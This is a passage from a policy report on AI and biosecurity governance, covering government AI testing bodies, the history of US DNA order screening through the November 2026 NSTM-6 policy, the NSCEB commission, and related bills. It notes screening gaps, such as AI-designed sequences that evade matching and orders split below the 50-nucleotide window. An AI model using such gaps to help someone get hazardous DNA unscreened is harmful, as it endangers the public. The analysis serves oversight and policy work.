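The AI Office has limited information about how companies monitor biological risks and respond to new findings before and after release. Anthropic chose to publish its five cases of possible misuse, but a less forthcoming company might not have.

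GovAI makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include assessing trusted access separately, reporting how well safeguards withstand biological misuse, tying each capability threshold to a named response, and reporting uplift in a standard format. The standard format would help the AI Office most if it also specified the baseline and the kind of study. Some changes would need new guidance or a revised Code. GovAI may benefit from more demanding assessments because it is a partner in SecureBio's contract to supply the Commission with biological tests, but the gaps it describes are real.

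### How the three compare

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Cannot compel testing | Cannot compel testing | Oversees a legal duty to assess and reduce biological risk |
| Access to models | Before release, by agreement; Kelly relayed reports of refusals in September 2026 | Before and after release, by agreement with five large developers | Relies largely on companies' own assessments |
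| Biological expertise | A dedicated team that includes virologists and bacteriologists | A chemical and biological lead, with experts from other agencies through TRAINS | Buys tests and quality checks from SecureBio and its partners |
| Transparency | Publishes combined results but few details of its tests | Publishes little about its biology tests | Receives reports that GovAI considers hard to compare |

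UK AISI seems to have the deepest in-house biological expertise, but a company can withdraw its access at any time. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position but depends most on others for the science. CAISI can call on government weapons experts and has agreements with the main American developers, but the public has little evidence for judging its biology work. A combination of the EU's legal duty and UK AISI's expertise would be stronger than any existing arrangement.

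### China and the International Dialogues

None of these bodies has authority over developers in China, though scientists there have raised similar concerns. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in London in April 2026. In July, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory cited the Dialogues to support their view that AI-enabled biological misuse is a near-term threat to global security. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), their paper, reports weaknesses in the biological safeguards of both Chinese and American models and calls for stronger testing and DNA screening. This is evidence of shared concern among researchers, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. The Belfer Center wants the US government to pursue formal talks with China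 on the spread of these technologies, modelled on earlier ones about nuclear terrorism.

### Why biology survived the turn to security

Both renamings narrowed the institutes' remits but kept biological misuse in them. The most likely reason is that biological weapons were a national security problem long before chatbots became a concern. Governments already had treaties, laboratories and cleared experts for dealing with them, and no political party objects to stopping a biological attack. Work on bias and misinformation, by contrast, had become part of a partisan argument about free speech.

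The companies probably helped too. They had already based their release rules on biological thresholds, so government testing for biological misuse gave them a second opinion on decisions they had to make anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the US institute before the change of administration and kept them afterwards.

Strength of evidence is a less convincing explanation, despite Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks", because the evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology. AI agents have broken into real computer systems, whereas the largest laboratory trial found no clear effect of AI on whether novices completed its main biology tasks. Officials seem to have given more weight to how severe and familiar the danger was.

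The change was also less drastic in Britain than in the United States. Under its new name, UK AISI kept studying loss of control, political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots. Lutnick's examples included none of these, though they did include foreign influence, which can overlap with persuasion.

In Washington, government AI testers kept working on biology while biosecurity staff were cut elsewhere in the government. At the end of the Biden administration, a White House team of about 30 people worked on biological security. After Trump returned to office, at times nobody at the White House worked solely on the subject, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which cites the Washington Post. Official interest recovered as AI models improved, and by August 2026 OpenAI had held several briefings on biological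 risks with the White House and about half a dozen agencies. The government had lost many of its own specialists and was getting part of its advice on these risks from a company whose models it was supposed to test.

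## DNA order screening in US executive actions on AI

The US government can refuse to fund laboratories that buy DNA from suppliers that don't screen their orders, though it cannot make AI companies submit models for testing. It first adopted this funding rule through President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, called for new screening rules that May, and issued a stricter policy in November 2026. Biosecurity advisers had proposed the same funding rule in 2006.

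### How suppliers screen an order

Laboratories usually order DNA by submitting the sequence they need through a supplier's website. The sequence is a string of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA.

Screening software compares an ordered DNA sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the "best match" method that the government recommended in 2010. It flags a stretch of DNA only if it resembles a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else in the database. This avoids false alarms over the many genes that dangerous organisms share with harmless ones. Policies also set a screening window, the shortest stretch that the software must be able to recognise. The window was 200 nucleotides in 2010 and is 50 in newer policies. A shorter window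 catches smaller fragments but produces more false alarms.

The supplier also confirms who the customer is and looks for warning signs, such as an odd payment method or a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. A customer who orders a sequence of concern has to show a legitimate use for it. A university virologist can point to an employer and published papers, but someone with neither may have to provide references.

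If the software flags an order, a human expert reviews it. Under the original protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, the expert could accept the order, accept it after more checks on the customer, or reject it. Many flagged orders are legitimate, since vaccine researchers need parts of dangerous viruses. If doubts remain, the supplier contacts the FBI. Suppliers also keep records so that investigators can trace orders. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping them for eight years, because prosecutors have that long to bring charges for illegal possession of a biological agent.

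Expert review of DNA orders is expensive, and it takes up a growing share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. Suppliers that skip it can charge less and deliver sooner. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, call this a free-rider problem, because responsible suppliers pay for protection that benefits everyone. This problem is the main economic argument for a compulsory screening rule and explains why some suppliers want one.

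Screening also has to keep both customers' orders and the hazard database confidential, because customers don't want competitors to see their designs and someone could use the database to choose a hazard to make. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT in 2019, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. AI design tools make screening harder because they can produce sequences that work like a known hazard without closely resembling it. Major suppliers have had to update their software in response.

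### The voluntary years

In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without any natural virus. By then at least one supplier, Blue Heron Biotech, was already screening orders. In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to have a short fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer. According to Epstein and colleagues, the suppliers wanted to prevent misuse but also to influence any regulation before an incident led Congress to write it hastily.

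In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended making screening standards compulsory and limiting federal funding to researchers who used compliant suppliers. Officials chose voluntary guidance because it was easier to update than a law and did not need a regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the guidance in October 2010. Five years later, a review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers were following it, and noted that a funding condition would give them a strong incentive to continue.

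Some experts came to favour stronger rules during this period. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins welcomed the 2010 guidance and advised against stricter rules, but in 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have required the state to certify suppliers. The bill's sponsors withdrew it.

The government began reviewing its guidance in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The review lapsed, then restarted in 2020. A draft released in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, cut the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50 for most orders, added RNA and single-stranded DNA, and covered makers of benchtop synthesizers. HHS finished the guidance in October 2023 and kept it voluntary.

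### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. It required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening DNA orders, and required agencies that fund life sciences research to make compliance a condition of their grants. NIST was to develop technical standards with industry, and the Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening systems.

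A government explanation of the order said the condition would create "powerful incentives" for screening, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. The President could impose the condition without Congress because the government sets the terms of its own grants.

The order also required developers of very large AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The general threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

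The lower threshold made sense because biological AI tools are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. But computing power is a crude measure of biological danger. It doesn't reflect whether the training data included human viruses, for example, and a small model built for one hazardous task could fall below even the lower threshold.

The reporting duty applied to AI developers and the screening rules to people who sell or buy DNA, so one could remain in force without the other. The reporting duty ended when Trump repealed the order, and his later order on biological research did not restore it.

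### The 2024 framework

OSTP published the ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarises on 29 April 2024, and revised it that September.

The framework covered all federally funded life sciences research that involved buying synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers. This included US-funded work abroad (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). From 26 April 2025, these researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework.

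A supplier that made this declaration committed to screen orders, check customers who wanted sequences of concern or benchtop machines, report suspicious purchases, keep records for at least three years and protect its data. It could choose its own screening software. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the screening window would shrink from 200 nucleotides on 13 October 2026. Benchtop manufacturers were also to start screening sequences that month.

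The September revision narrowed the definition of a sequence of concern. The April version included any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin, while the revision included only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Epstein and colleagues describe this change as a significant break with earlier US policy. The narrower definition should reduce false alarms over harmless parts of a dangerous organism, but its effectiveness depends on how well scientists understand what each gene does.

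The framework's greatest weakness was that it let suppliers declare their own compliance. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were supposed to provide the standards and tests needed to make those declarations meaningful, but neither had finished when Trump took office.

### Repeal, a new order and a missed deadline

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110 on the grounds that it hindered AI innovation, and Trump did so in January 2025. DNA screening suffered as a side effect. Trump did not withdraw the screening framework, which was a separate document, but Mehta and Hopkins point out that its legal standing became doubtful once the order behind it was repealed.

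On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's funding condition was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Most of the order concerns experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, which a separate July 2026 policy now covers. The order also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework, called for stronger enforcement, and raised the possibility of rules for privately funded buyers.

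AI policy groups helped keep attention on DNA order screening. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Weathers (2025), who worked for the AI campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the new order for putting "America First" by making it harder for bad actors to obtain genetic material. The submission shows how readily supporters could restate the case for screening in the new administration's terms.

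Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought screening back into AI policy. Its biosecurity section recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that this be enforced rather than left to voluntary declarations. It also recommended that OSTP help suppliers share information about potentially malicious customers, and gave CAISI a role in building and updating tests of AI models' national security risks. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* cites the plan as evidence of the administration's support for screening. But the plan only made recommendations and could not itself bind laboratories or suppliers.

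The 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new framework. For the next 15 months, researchers and suppliers had only the old framework, which the government had promised to replace. Suppliers had little reason to buy new screening systems until they knew what the new framework would require.

### What NSTM-6 requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The requirements take effect in phases and apply in full from October 2027.

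To be approved, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

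The biggest change from 2024 is that someone other than the supplier will check whether screening works. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and attack the screening systems to find their weaknesses. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve.

The rules for benchtop machines are also stricter. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and it may work offline only under limited conditions that NIST has checked. Checks at the point of sale could not have controlled what buyers made later.

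Penalties give the policy much of its force. The government can pursue violations under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it. Violators can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

### The same order under both policies

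Suppose a scientist developing a vaccine wants a 300-nucleotide piece of DNA that contains a sequence of concern. The table shows what each policy requires, depending on who the scientist works for and how they obtain the DNA.

| | 2024 framework, as written | NSTM-6, in full force |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded laboratory orders from a supplier | The supplier vouches for its own screening, checks the order and the customer, and keeps records for three years | A NIST-verified screener checks the order and reports the flag, and the certified supplier verifies the customer and keeps records for eight years |
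| Privately funded company orders from a supplier | No screening duty | No screening duty |
| Federally funded laboratory uses a new benchtop machine | The manufacturer checks the buyer, and sequence screening begins in October 2026 | The machine refuses the job until a verified screener authorises it |

Under NSTM-6, a vaccine scientist at a funded laboratory should still get the DNA, but federal authorities will receive a report of the order even if the supplier is satisfied that it is legitimate. If many legitimate orders produce reports, officials will need a quick way to identify the few that deserve investigation.

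Federal screening policy still doesn't require the private company's supplier to screen the order, though the supplier may do so anyway, as most large suppliers do. The company could also buy a benchtop machine without the new controls. Other laws, such as export controls and the rules on select agents, still apply to some sequences.

### How much of the market the policy covers

Mehta and Hopkins estimate, based on market research, that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. About three-quarters of American customers receive federal funding, according to Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins in a WIRED podcast transcribed by Podchaser. Multiplying the two shares suggests that NSTM-6 will directly cover 22.5% to 30% of world purchases. Covering every American buyer would add 7.5 to 10 percentage points.

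This estimate treats a share of customers as a share of spending. Drug companies are among the largest buyers, and many of their orders involve no federal money, so the true figure could be lower. If federally funded buyers made only half of American purchases, the policy would cover 15% to 20% of the world market.

Coverage of pathogen research matters more than coverage of the whole market, because few other customers need sequences of concern. Nobody appears to have published the share of American pathogen research that has no federal funding. If that share were 10%, NSTM-6 would cover 27% to 36% of world purchases of sequences of concern, and if it were 40%, NSTM-6 would cover 18% to 24%. Both estimates assume that the United States buys the same share of these sequences as it does of all synthetic DNA.

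The policy will also affect sales it does not directly cover. A foreign supplier that wants federally funded American customers has to meet American standards, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that rules for the entire American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

None of these percentages measures the reduction in the risk of an attack. Ordinary customers choose suppliers for price and quality, but an attacker would look for one that doesn't screen, and there may be many. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the 69 probably include many of the largest suppliers. Two of the four researchers work for organisations that provide screening tools, so they have an interest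 in wider adoption, but public information about screening is indeed scarce.

Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. NSTM-6's public list makes that secrecy harder to maintain. Buyers need the list to comply, but it also shows which suppliers aren't certified.

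### Criticism of NSTM-6

Several prominent specialists welcomed the policy but also listed its faults. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, includes the views of three of them.

Drew Endy of Stanford, who corresponded with The Guardian's reporter about the smallpox order in 2006, considers the move from voluntary practice to verification real progress. He worries that NIST must do a great deal in a short time without guaranteed adequate funding. This may be the most serious practical objection, because certification depends on verified screeners and a delay at NIST would hold up everything else. The policy also makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

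Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped found SecureDNA, thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some of its key wording vague. He worries that the 50-nucleotide minimum could let people avoid screening by dividing up their purchases, and that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. He hopes suppliers will respond by screening all customers. Zakaria and colleagues report that many suppliers failed to recognise suspicious patterns across orders in tests of existing screening systems, which supports his general concern. The AI Action Plan recommended better information sharing between suppliers, which would address part of this problem.

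Esvelt also expects a heavy workload for institutions' biosafety officers. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz similarly warn that the wider shift towards regulating sequences could overburden institutions with few resources and produce oversight that looks thorough on paper but adds little protection. A small college may not be able to hire compliance staff as a large university can, and may give the work to someone who already has several other jobs.

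Gronvall objects to what the policy leaves out. It applies only in the United States, and scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. It also doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, because it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other general biological defences.

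### Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, a month after OSTP revised its framework. Customers are expected to tell suppliers when an order contains a sequence of concern and to show that they have a legitimate use. Both should keep records of these orders for at least three years. Suppliers should also verify every customer and ask for updated details every 18 months. The guidance covers benchtop machines as well. Compliance is voluntary, and Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

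The European Commission proposed a much stronger rule in its Biotech Act of December 2025. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union would have to screen, regardless of who its customers are. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

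The private company in the example above would therefore face screening in the EU under the proposed act. In Britain, screening would depend on whether its supplier followed the guidance. The EU act would close the main gap in NSTM-6, but each member state would enforce it separately, and some might be less demanding than others.

### Whether AI policy helped screening

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI sped up federal policy on DNA order screening. Advisers had recommended since 2006 that the government make screening a condition of federal funding, but no administration had done so. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a framework with such a condition six months after Biden signed the order. Biosecurity specialists had already done most of the technical work for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) guidance, so the order mainly added a deadline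 and presidential authority.

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on DNA order screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, including letters and bills as well as binding measures. Only four of the 18 mention AI in their titles. The COVID-19 pandemic also contributed to the increase by making biosecurity more prominent, as did DNA suppliers, who wanted rules that would apply to their competitors.

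Tying screening to AI then exposed it to a dispute that had little to do with DNA. Biden's order became a partisan target because of its demands on AI companies, and its repeal interrupted screening work that both parties supported. The 50-nucleotide window, due in October 2026 under the old framework, will now take full effect a year later. Something similar happened outside AI policy in New Zealand, where the government put compulsory screening into a gene technology bill that stalled over provisions on genetically modified organisms.

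AI policy explains only part of the delay. OSTP missed its 2025 deadline under an order on biological research, while the AI Action Plan was also calling for stronger screening. A biosecurity order from Biden might have been repealed too, since a new president can revoke any predecessor's executive order. Screening recovered because it had supporters in both fields and both parties, and the new version has the independent checks that the 2024 framework lacked.

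The connection with AI has probably helped on balance. It turned an old recommendation into a funding rule, and the setback lasted about a year for the screening window and somewhat longer for the funding condition. But NSTM-6 is executive policy, so a future president could weaken it as quickly as Trump repealed Biden's order. Only legislation could prevent that and cover private buyers, and two bills in Congress would do both. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the AI executives in signing the open letter of June 2026.

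## The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and AI

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) has advised Congress since 2022. It supports enforceable DNA screening, which Congress can require for private buyers but current White House policy does not. The commission also takes a close interest in AI, mainly as a way to keep American biotechnology ahead of China's. Preventing a biological catastrophe is a much smaller part of its work.

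### Mandate, members and lifespan

Congress created the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, one of the annual acts that set military policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), the commission is an independent body in the legislative branch, set up to review advances in emerging biotechnology "and associated technologies". Four of its 11 members sit in Congress, two from each chamber and two from each party. The other seven come from industry, universities and government. Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, chairs the commission.

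The commission consulted more than 1,800 people before publishing its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. All the commissioners supported the report's 49 recommendations. The main one is that the government should spend at least $15 billion over five years to draw more private money into American biotechnology.

The closest precedent is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it and later joined the biotechnology commission. Jason Matheny of RAND was also a member of the AI commission. Both commissions warned that China might overtake the United States and asked for tens of billions of dollars or close to it.

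The two commissions differ most in how they could follow up on their advice. The AI commission had no sitting members of Congress and closed seven months after its final report. The biotechnology commission includes four legislators who can introduce its recommendations as bills, and the law gave it 18 months after its own report to promote them.

Those 18 months ended in early October 2026, but on 15 October the commission released a paper on microbial and other biological alternatives to chemical fertilisers (Bergeson, 2026, *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America’s Fertilizer Supply*). In August it had held a forum in Seattle about the gap between American research and manufacturing, according to Jackson's *As U.S.-China biotech race heats up* (2026). The *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (Bill Sponsor), a bill in the previous Congress,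 would have kept the commission open until 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether Congress adopted that date.

### What the staff thought of AI in 2024

In January 2024 the commission's staff wrote four short papers on AI and biology, which the commission did not formally adopt. NSCEB's *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) reprints them. The first paper lists three risks, starting with the risk that the United States might fail to take advantage of AI and lose ground to competitors. Few AI safety researchers would put that first. The other two are that AI might help someone make a harmful biological agent and that inaccurate models might waste researchers' time.

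In the third paper, on misuse, the staff judged that chatbots "do not significantly increase the risk" of a bioweapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet and could not teach laboratory skills. The staff worried more that biological AI tools might help experts design more dangerous pathogens or sequences that evade screening. These judgements were consistent with the planning exercises that RAND and OpenAI published around the same time.

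The staff's judgement that experts who use chatbots were not a current concern has held up poorly. In the same table, however, the staff noted that a chatbot could help an expert think of new pathogens and ways to spread them. When SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.5 two years later, they thought experienced attackers might benefit from it more than novices would.

### AI, data and China in the final report

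In their final report, the commissioners expect AI to turn biology into a branch of engineering. They predict that "there will be a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and fear that the United States will never catch up if China gets there first. Their strategy is to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

The commissioners conclude that whoever has the best biological data will build the best models, and they want the government to treat such data as a "strategic resource". Their favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. It depended on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, mostly one at a time, and recorded to strict standards.

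Four recommendations would put this into practice:

- The Department of Energy would build a Web of Biological Data, a single place where researchers could find data from many sources.
- NIST would spend two years defining and testing standards for "AI-ready" data and another three putting them fully into effect. Data would need machine-readable descriptions, for example, and researchers would have to make it available to other software within a year of collecting it.
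- The Department of the Interior would sequence the genomes of organisms on public land, starting with five national parks.
- The National Science Foundation would fund at least five new "cloud labs", automated laboratories that scientists control remotely and that can produce data in bulk.

The commissioners also want to stop China from obtaining sensitive American data. But they define sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or group. Their other examples of data that may need protection are mostly medical or commercial, such as farm yields. They do not single out data about dangerous viruses, even though their definition of biological data includes viruses.

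The commission's definition of sensitive data would not lead officials to restrict hazardous virus data, which is a serious omission. A national programme to standardise and combine biological data could produce the kind of dataset that the National Academies committee advised agencies to watch for, because it might let AI tools design new viruses. The commission does plan access controls for the Web of Biological Data, and officials could use them to restrict hazardous virus data, but they would have to decide to do so on their own.

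The commissioners' concerns about misuse are mostly about states. They cite the State Department's assessments that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and that some Chinese research may violate the Biological Weapons Convention. They call the potential of non-state groups "deeply concerning", but their proposals on misuse include investment rules, export controls, military exercises and better intelligence. These would do little to stop a lone attacker in the United States who uses an American chatbot.

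A separate recommendation on safety would help more. The commissioners suggest a new body, probably in the Commerce Department, to take over biosafety and biosecurity rules now scattered across agencies. It would look for emerging risks, fund new safety tools, enforce DNA screening and license high-containment laboratories. It could also fund machine learning that estimates how dangerous an unfamiliar sequence is. Its duties would include testing "advanced tools", which might cover AI models, though the commissioners do not mention them there.

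The commissioners cite ChatGPT as a lesson about regulation in their argument for this body. After its release, many industry leaders called for a pause on large AI experiments because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and the government took a year to create the US AI Safety Institute. The commissioners think this slow response damaged confidence in the government. They want biotechnology rules that adapt early so that nobody has to stop work suddenly. They regard a pause as a harm that better government would avoid, although its supporters saw it as a reasonable response to a dangerous technology.

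### Counting opportunity and harm

Counting the commission's proposals gives a rough measure of its priorities. Its fourth staff paper of 2024 sets out 11 policy options. Seven promote innovation, through computing power, shared data and cloud labs, for example. Three address harm through guidance on publishing potentially dangerous computer code, an independent group to assess models' biological risks, and regular intelligence assessments. The last option, an analysis of how the United States compares with its rivals, belongs with the innovation options because it would help officials avoid oversight that gives up a competitive advantage.

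Only one of the 49 final recommendations mentions AI in its wording, and it concerns AI-ready data. But AI is part of the commission's case for six of the nine recommendations in the chapter on innovation. These are the four data proposals, the safety recommendation, and the one on keeping American data from China. The commissioners fear that AI would help the Chinese military exploit that data.

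| | Opportunity or competitiveness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Options in the 2024 staff paper | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Final recommendations that name AI | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| Recommendations in the innovation chapter explained partly by AI | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The balance favours opportunity by at least two to one, and the data recommendation counted under harm is partly about competition too. But the commissioners ranked their proposals, writing that Congress "must" act on the most important ones and "should" act on the rest. Both of the harm recommendations in the last row are ones Congress "must" act on, compared with only one of the four about opportunity. The commission therefore took safety seriously, even though few of its proposals were about it.

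The most important proposal dropped between 2024 and 2025 was an independent group to assess models, which the staff had wanted NIST to oversee. None of the commission's 49 recommendations, as worded, calls for testing AI models. The commissioners may have left this out because the US AI Safety Institute was already doing some of the work, but no law specifically protected that institute.

### From recommendations to law

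The four legislators on the commission introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act on 9 April 2025, the day after the final report came out. The bill would carry out the report's first recommendation by creating a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. The office's director would advise the president, publish a national strategy every five years and help agencies settle who regulates what. The bill would also make approval easier for products that regulators already understand well. Its supporters extend well beyond biosecurity groups and include the American Society for Microbiology and the Corn Refiners Association.

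The commission has had most of its success through the annual defence acts. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) traces several provisions of the fiscal year 2025 act to proposals the commission made in May 2024. One of these provisions, according to NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), requires the Defense Department to publish a biotechnology roadmap every year.

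President Trump signed the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) describes the act as an investment in biotechnology to strengthen national security. The compromise version included the BIOSECURE Act, which stops federal agencies and recipients of federal grants or loans from using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" (McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*). The measure closely matches one of the commission's recommendations about Chinese suppliers, but the commission deserves only part of the credit because Congress had been debating it since 2024.

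More than a dozen of the biotechnology commission's 49 recommendations, or at least a quarter, became law within nine months through the 2026 act. By comparison, the government had carried out about 20% of the AI commission's recommendations by December 2024, more than three years after that commission closed. The two figures come from different counts, and a recommendation can count as law even if Congress adopted only a weak version of it. The biotechnology commission wanted Congress to spend at least $5 billion on a research challenge to make biology predictable enough to engineer. According to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, the 2026 act calls for an assessment of whether a research challenge would be worthwhile, as part of proposals to improve the Defense Department's biotechnology strategy.

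Congress was still adding provisions in 2026. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee released its version of the 2027 defence bill, which the commission welcomed for treating biotechnology as a defence priority (NSCEB (2026)). NSCEB's *Biotech further cemented as top tech priority for defense* lists proposals that include a pilot programme for flame-resistant military uniforms and yearly reports on supply chains. These measures may be useful, but they have little to do with preventing a pandemic.

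It is unclear whether Congress has authorised NIST to write the biological data standards the commission proposed. But Trump's AI Action Plan recommended minimum quality standards for the biological data used to train AI, and suggested exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of organisms on federal land. Both closely resemble the commission's proposals.

### Competitiveness and catastrophe as arguments

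AI safety groups usually start from the worst that AI could help someone do, then ask which tests, safeguards or limits would prevent it. A policy agenda built around harm is very different from the commission's. The Belfer Center, for example, organised its August 2026 report around preventing, detecting, attributing and responding to biological threats, with sections on the risks of general-purpose AI models, the governance of biological data and developers' legal liability. The commission deliberately left most biodefence to others, including the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, because many biological threats do not depend on biotechnology.

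Bills framed around competitiveness are easier to pass. They provide money, factories and jobs to many states, and require little of American companies except that they stop relying on certain Chinese suppliers. They also fit well in the defence act, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Federation of American Scientists endorsed the commission's report mainly for its promised benefits to growth and competitiveness (Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025)). But the framing cannot fully explain the commission's success, since having four legislators as members must have helped too.

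This argument also makes some safety measures harder to defend. If the greatest danger is falling behind China, a rule that delays an American model or restricts American data seems to help China. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* describes the commission as treating biotechnology as a zero-sum game. The commissioners favour working with China "where prudent" on biosafety and biosecurity standards, but that is hard to combine with a strategy of slowing China down.

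Warnings of catastrophe have worked better for securing rules that restrict people. They helped bring about the companies' biological thresholds and the funding condition for DNA screening. However, such rules burden companies and researchers, who may resist them, and the rules can become partisan, as Biden's order on AI did. An agenda focused on dangerous models can also leave out things the commission cares about, such as domestic capacity to manufacture medicines, which would matter in any serious outbreak.

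Some policies can draw on both security and economic arguments. Mehta and Hopkins point out that nearly all the independent companies that screen DNA orders for suppliers are American, so strict domestic rules could create an export industry as well as improve security. They compare this to drug testing, where strict American standards gave American testing companies an early lead. The same case is harder to make for compulsory biological tests of AI models, because the developers who would bear the cost are the companies the US government most wants to be ahead of China.

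## Bills in Congress and the states that join AI and biosecurity

By December 2026 Congress had not required DNA suppliers to screen their orders or AI developers to test their models for biological risks. Members had introduced bills to do both, along with milder ones to study the risk, write voluntary standards or improve biological data. Most had not reached a committee vote when the Belfer Center compiled its list of proposals in August 2026. H.R. 3029 got furthest, passing the House, but it would not require anyone to screen orders.

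| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4704 (2023) | Eshoo, Crenshaw | Federal assessment of AI's biological risks | Lapsed without a committee vote |
| S. 501 (2025) | Budd, Markey | Health department strategy for AI-related threats | No committee vote by August 2026 |
| S. 2356 (2023) | Hickenlooper, Budd | Updated and more formal screening guidance | Lapsed without a committee vote |
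| H.R. 4702 / S. 2400 (2023) | Eshoo; Markey | Compulsory screening and record-keeping | Lapsed without a committee vote |
| H.R. 9194 (2024) | Caraveo, McCormick | NIST standards for screening | Lapsed after a committee markup |
| H.R. 3029 (2025) | Salinas, McCormick | Voluntary NIST standards for screening | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| S. 3741 (2026) | Cotton, Klobuchar | Compulsory screening for the whole US market | In committee |
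| H.R. 10197 (2026) | Bipartisan | Security of DNA and RNA synthesis | In committee |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Romney and others | Commerce Department review of frontier models before release | Lapsed without a committee vote |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn | Energy Department evaluation of frontier models before release | No committee vote by August 2026 |
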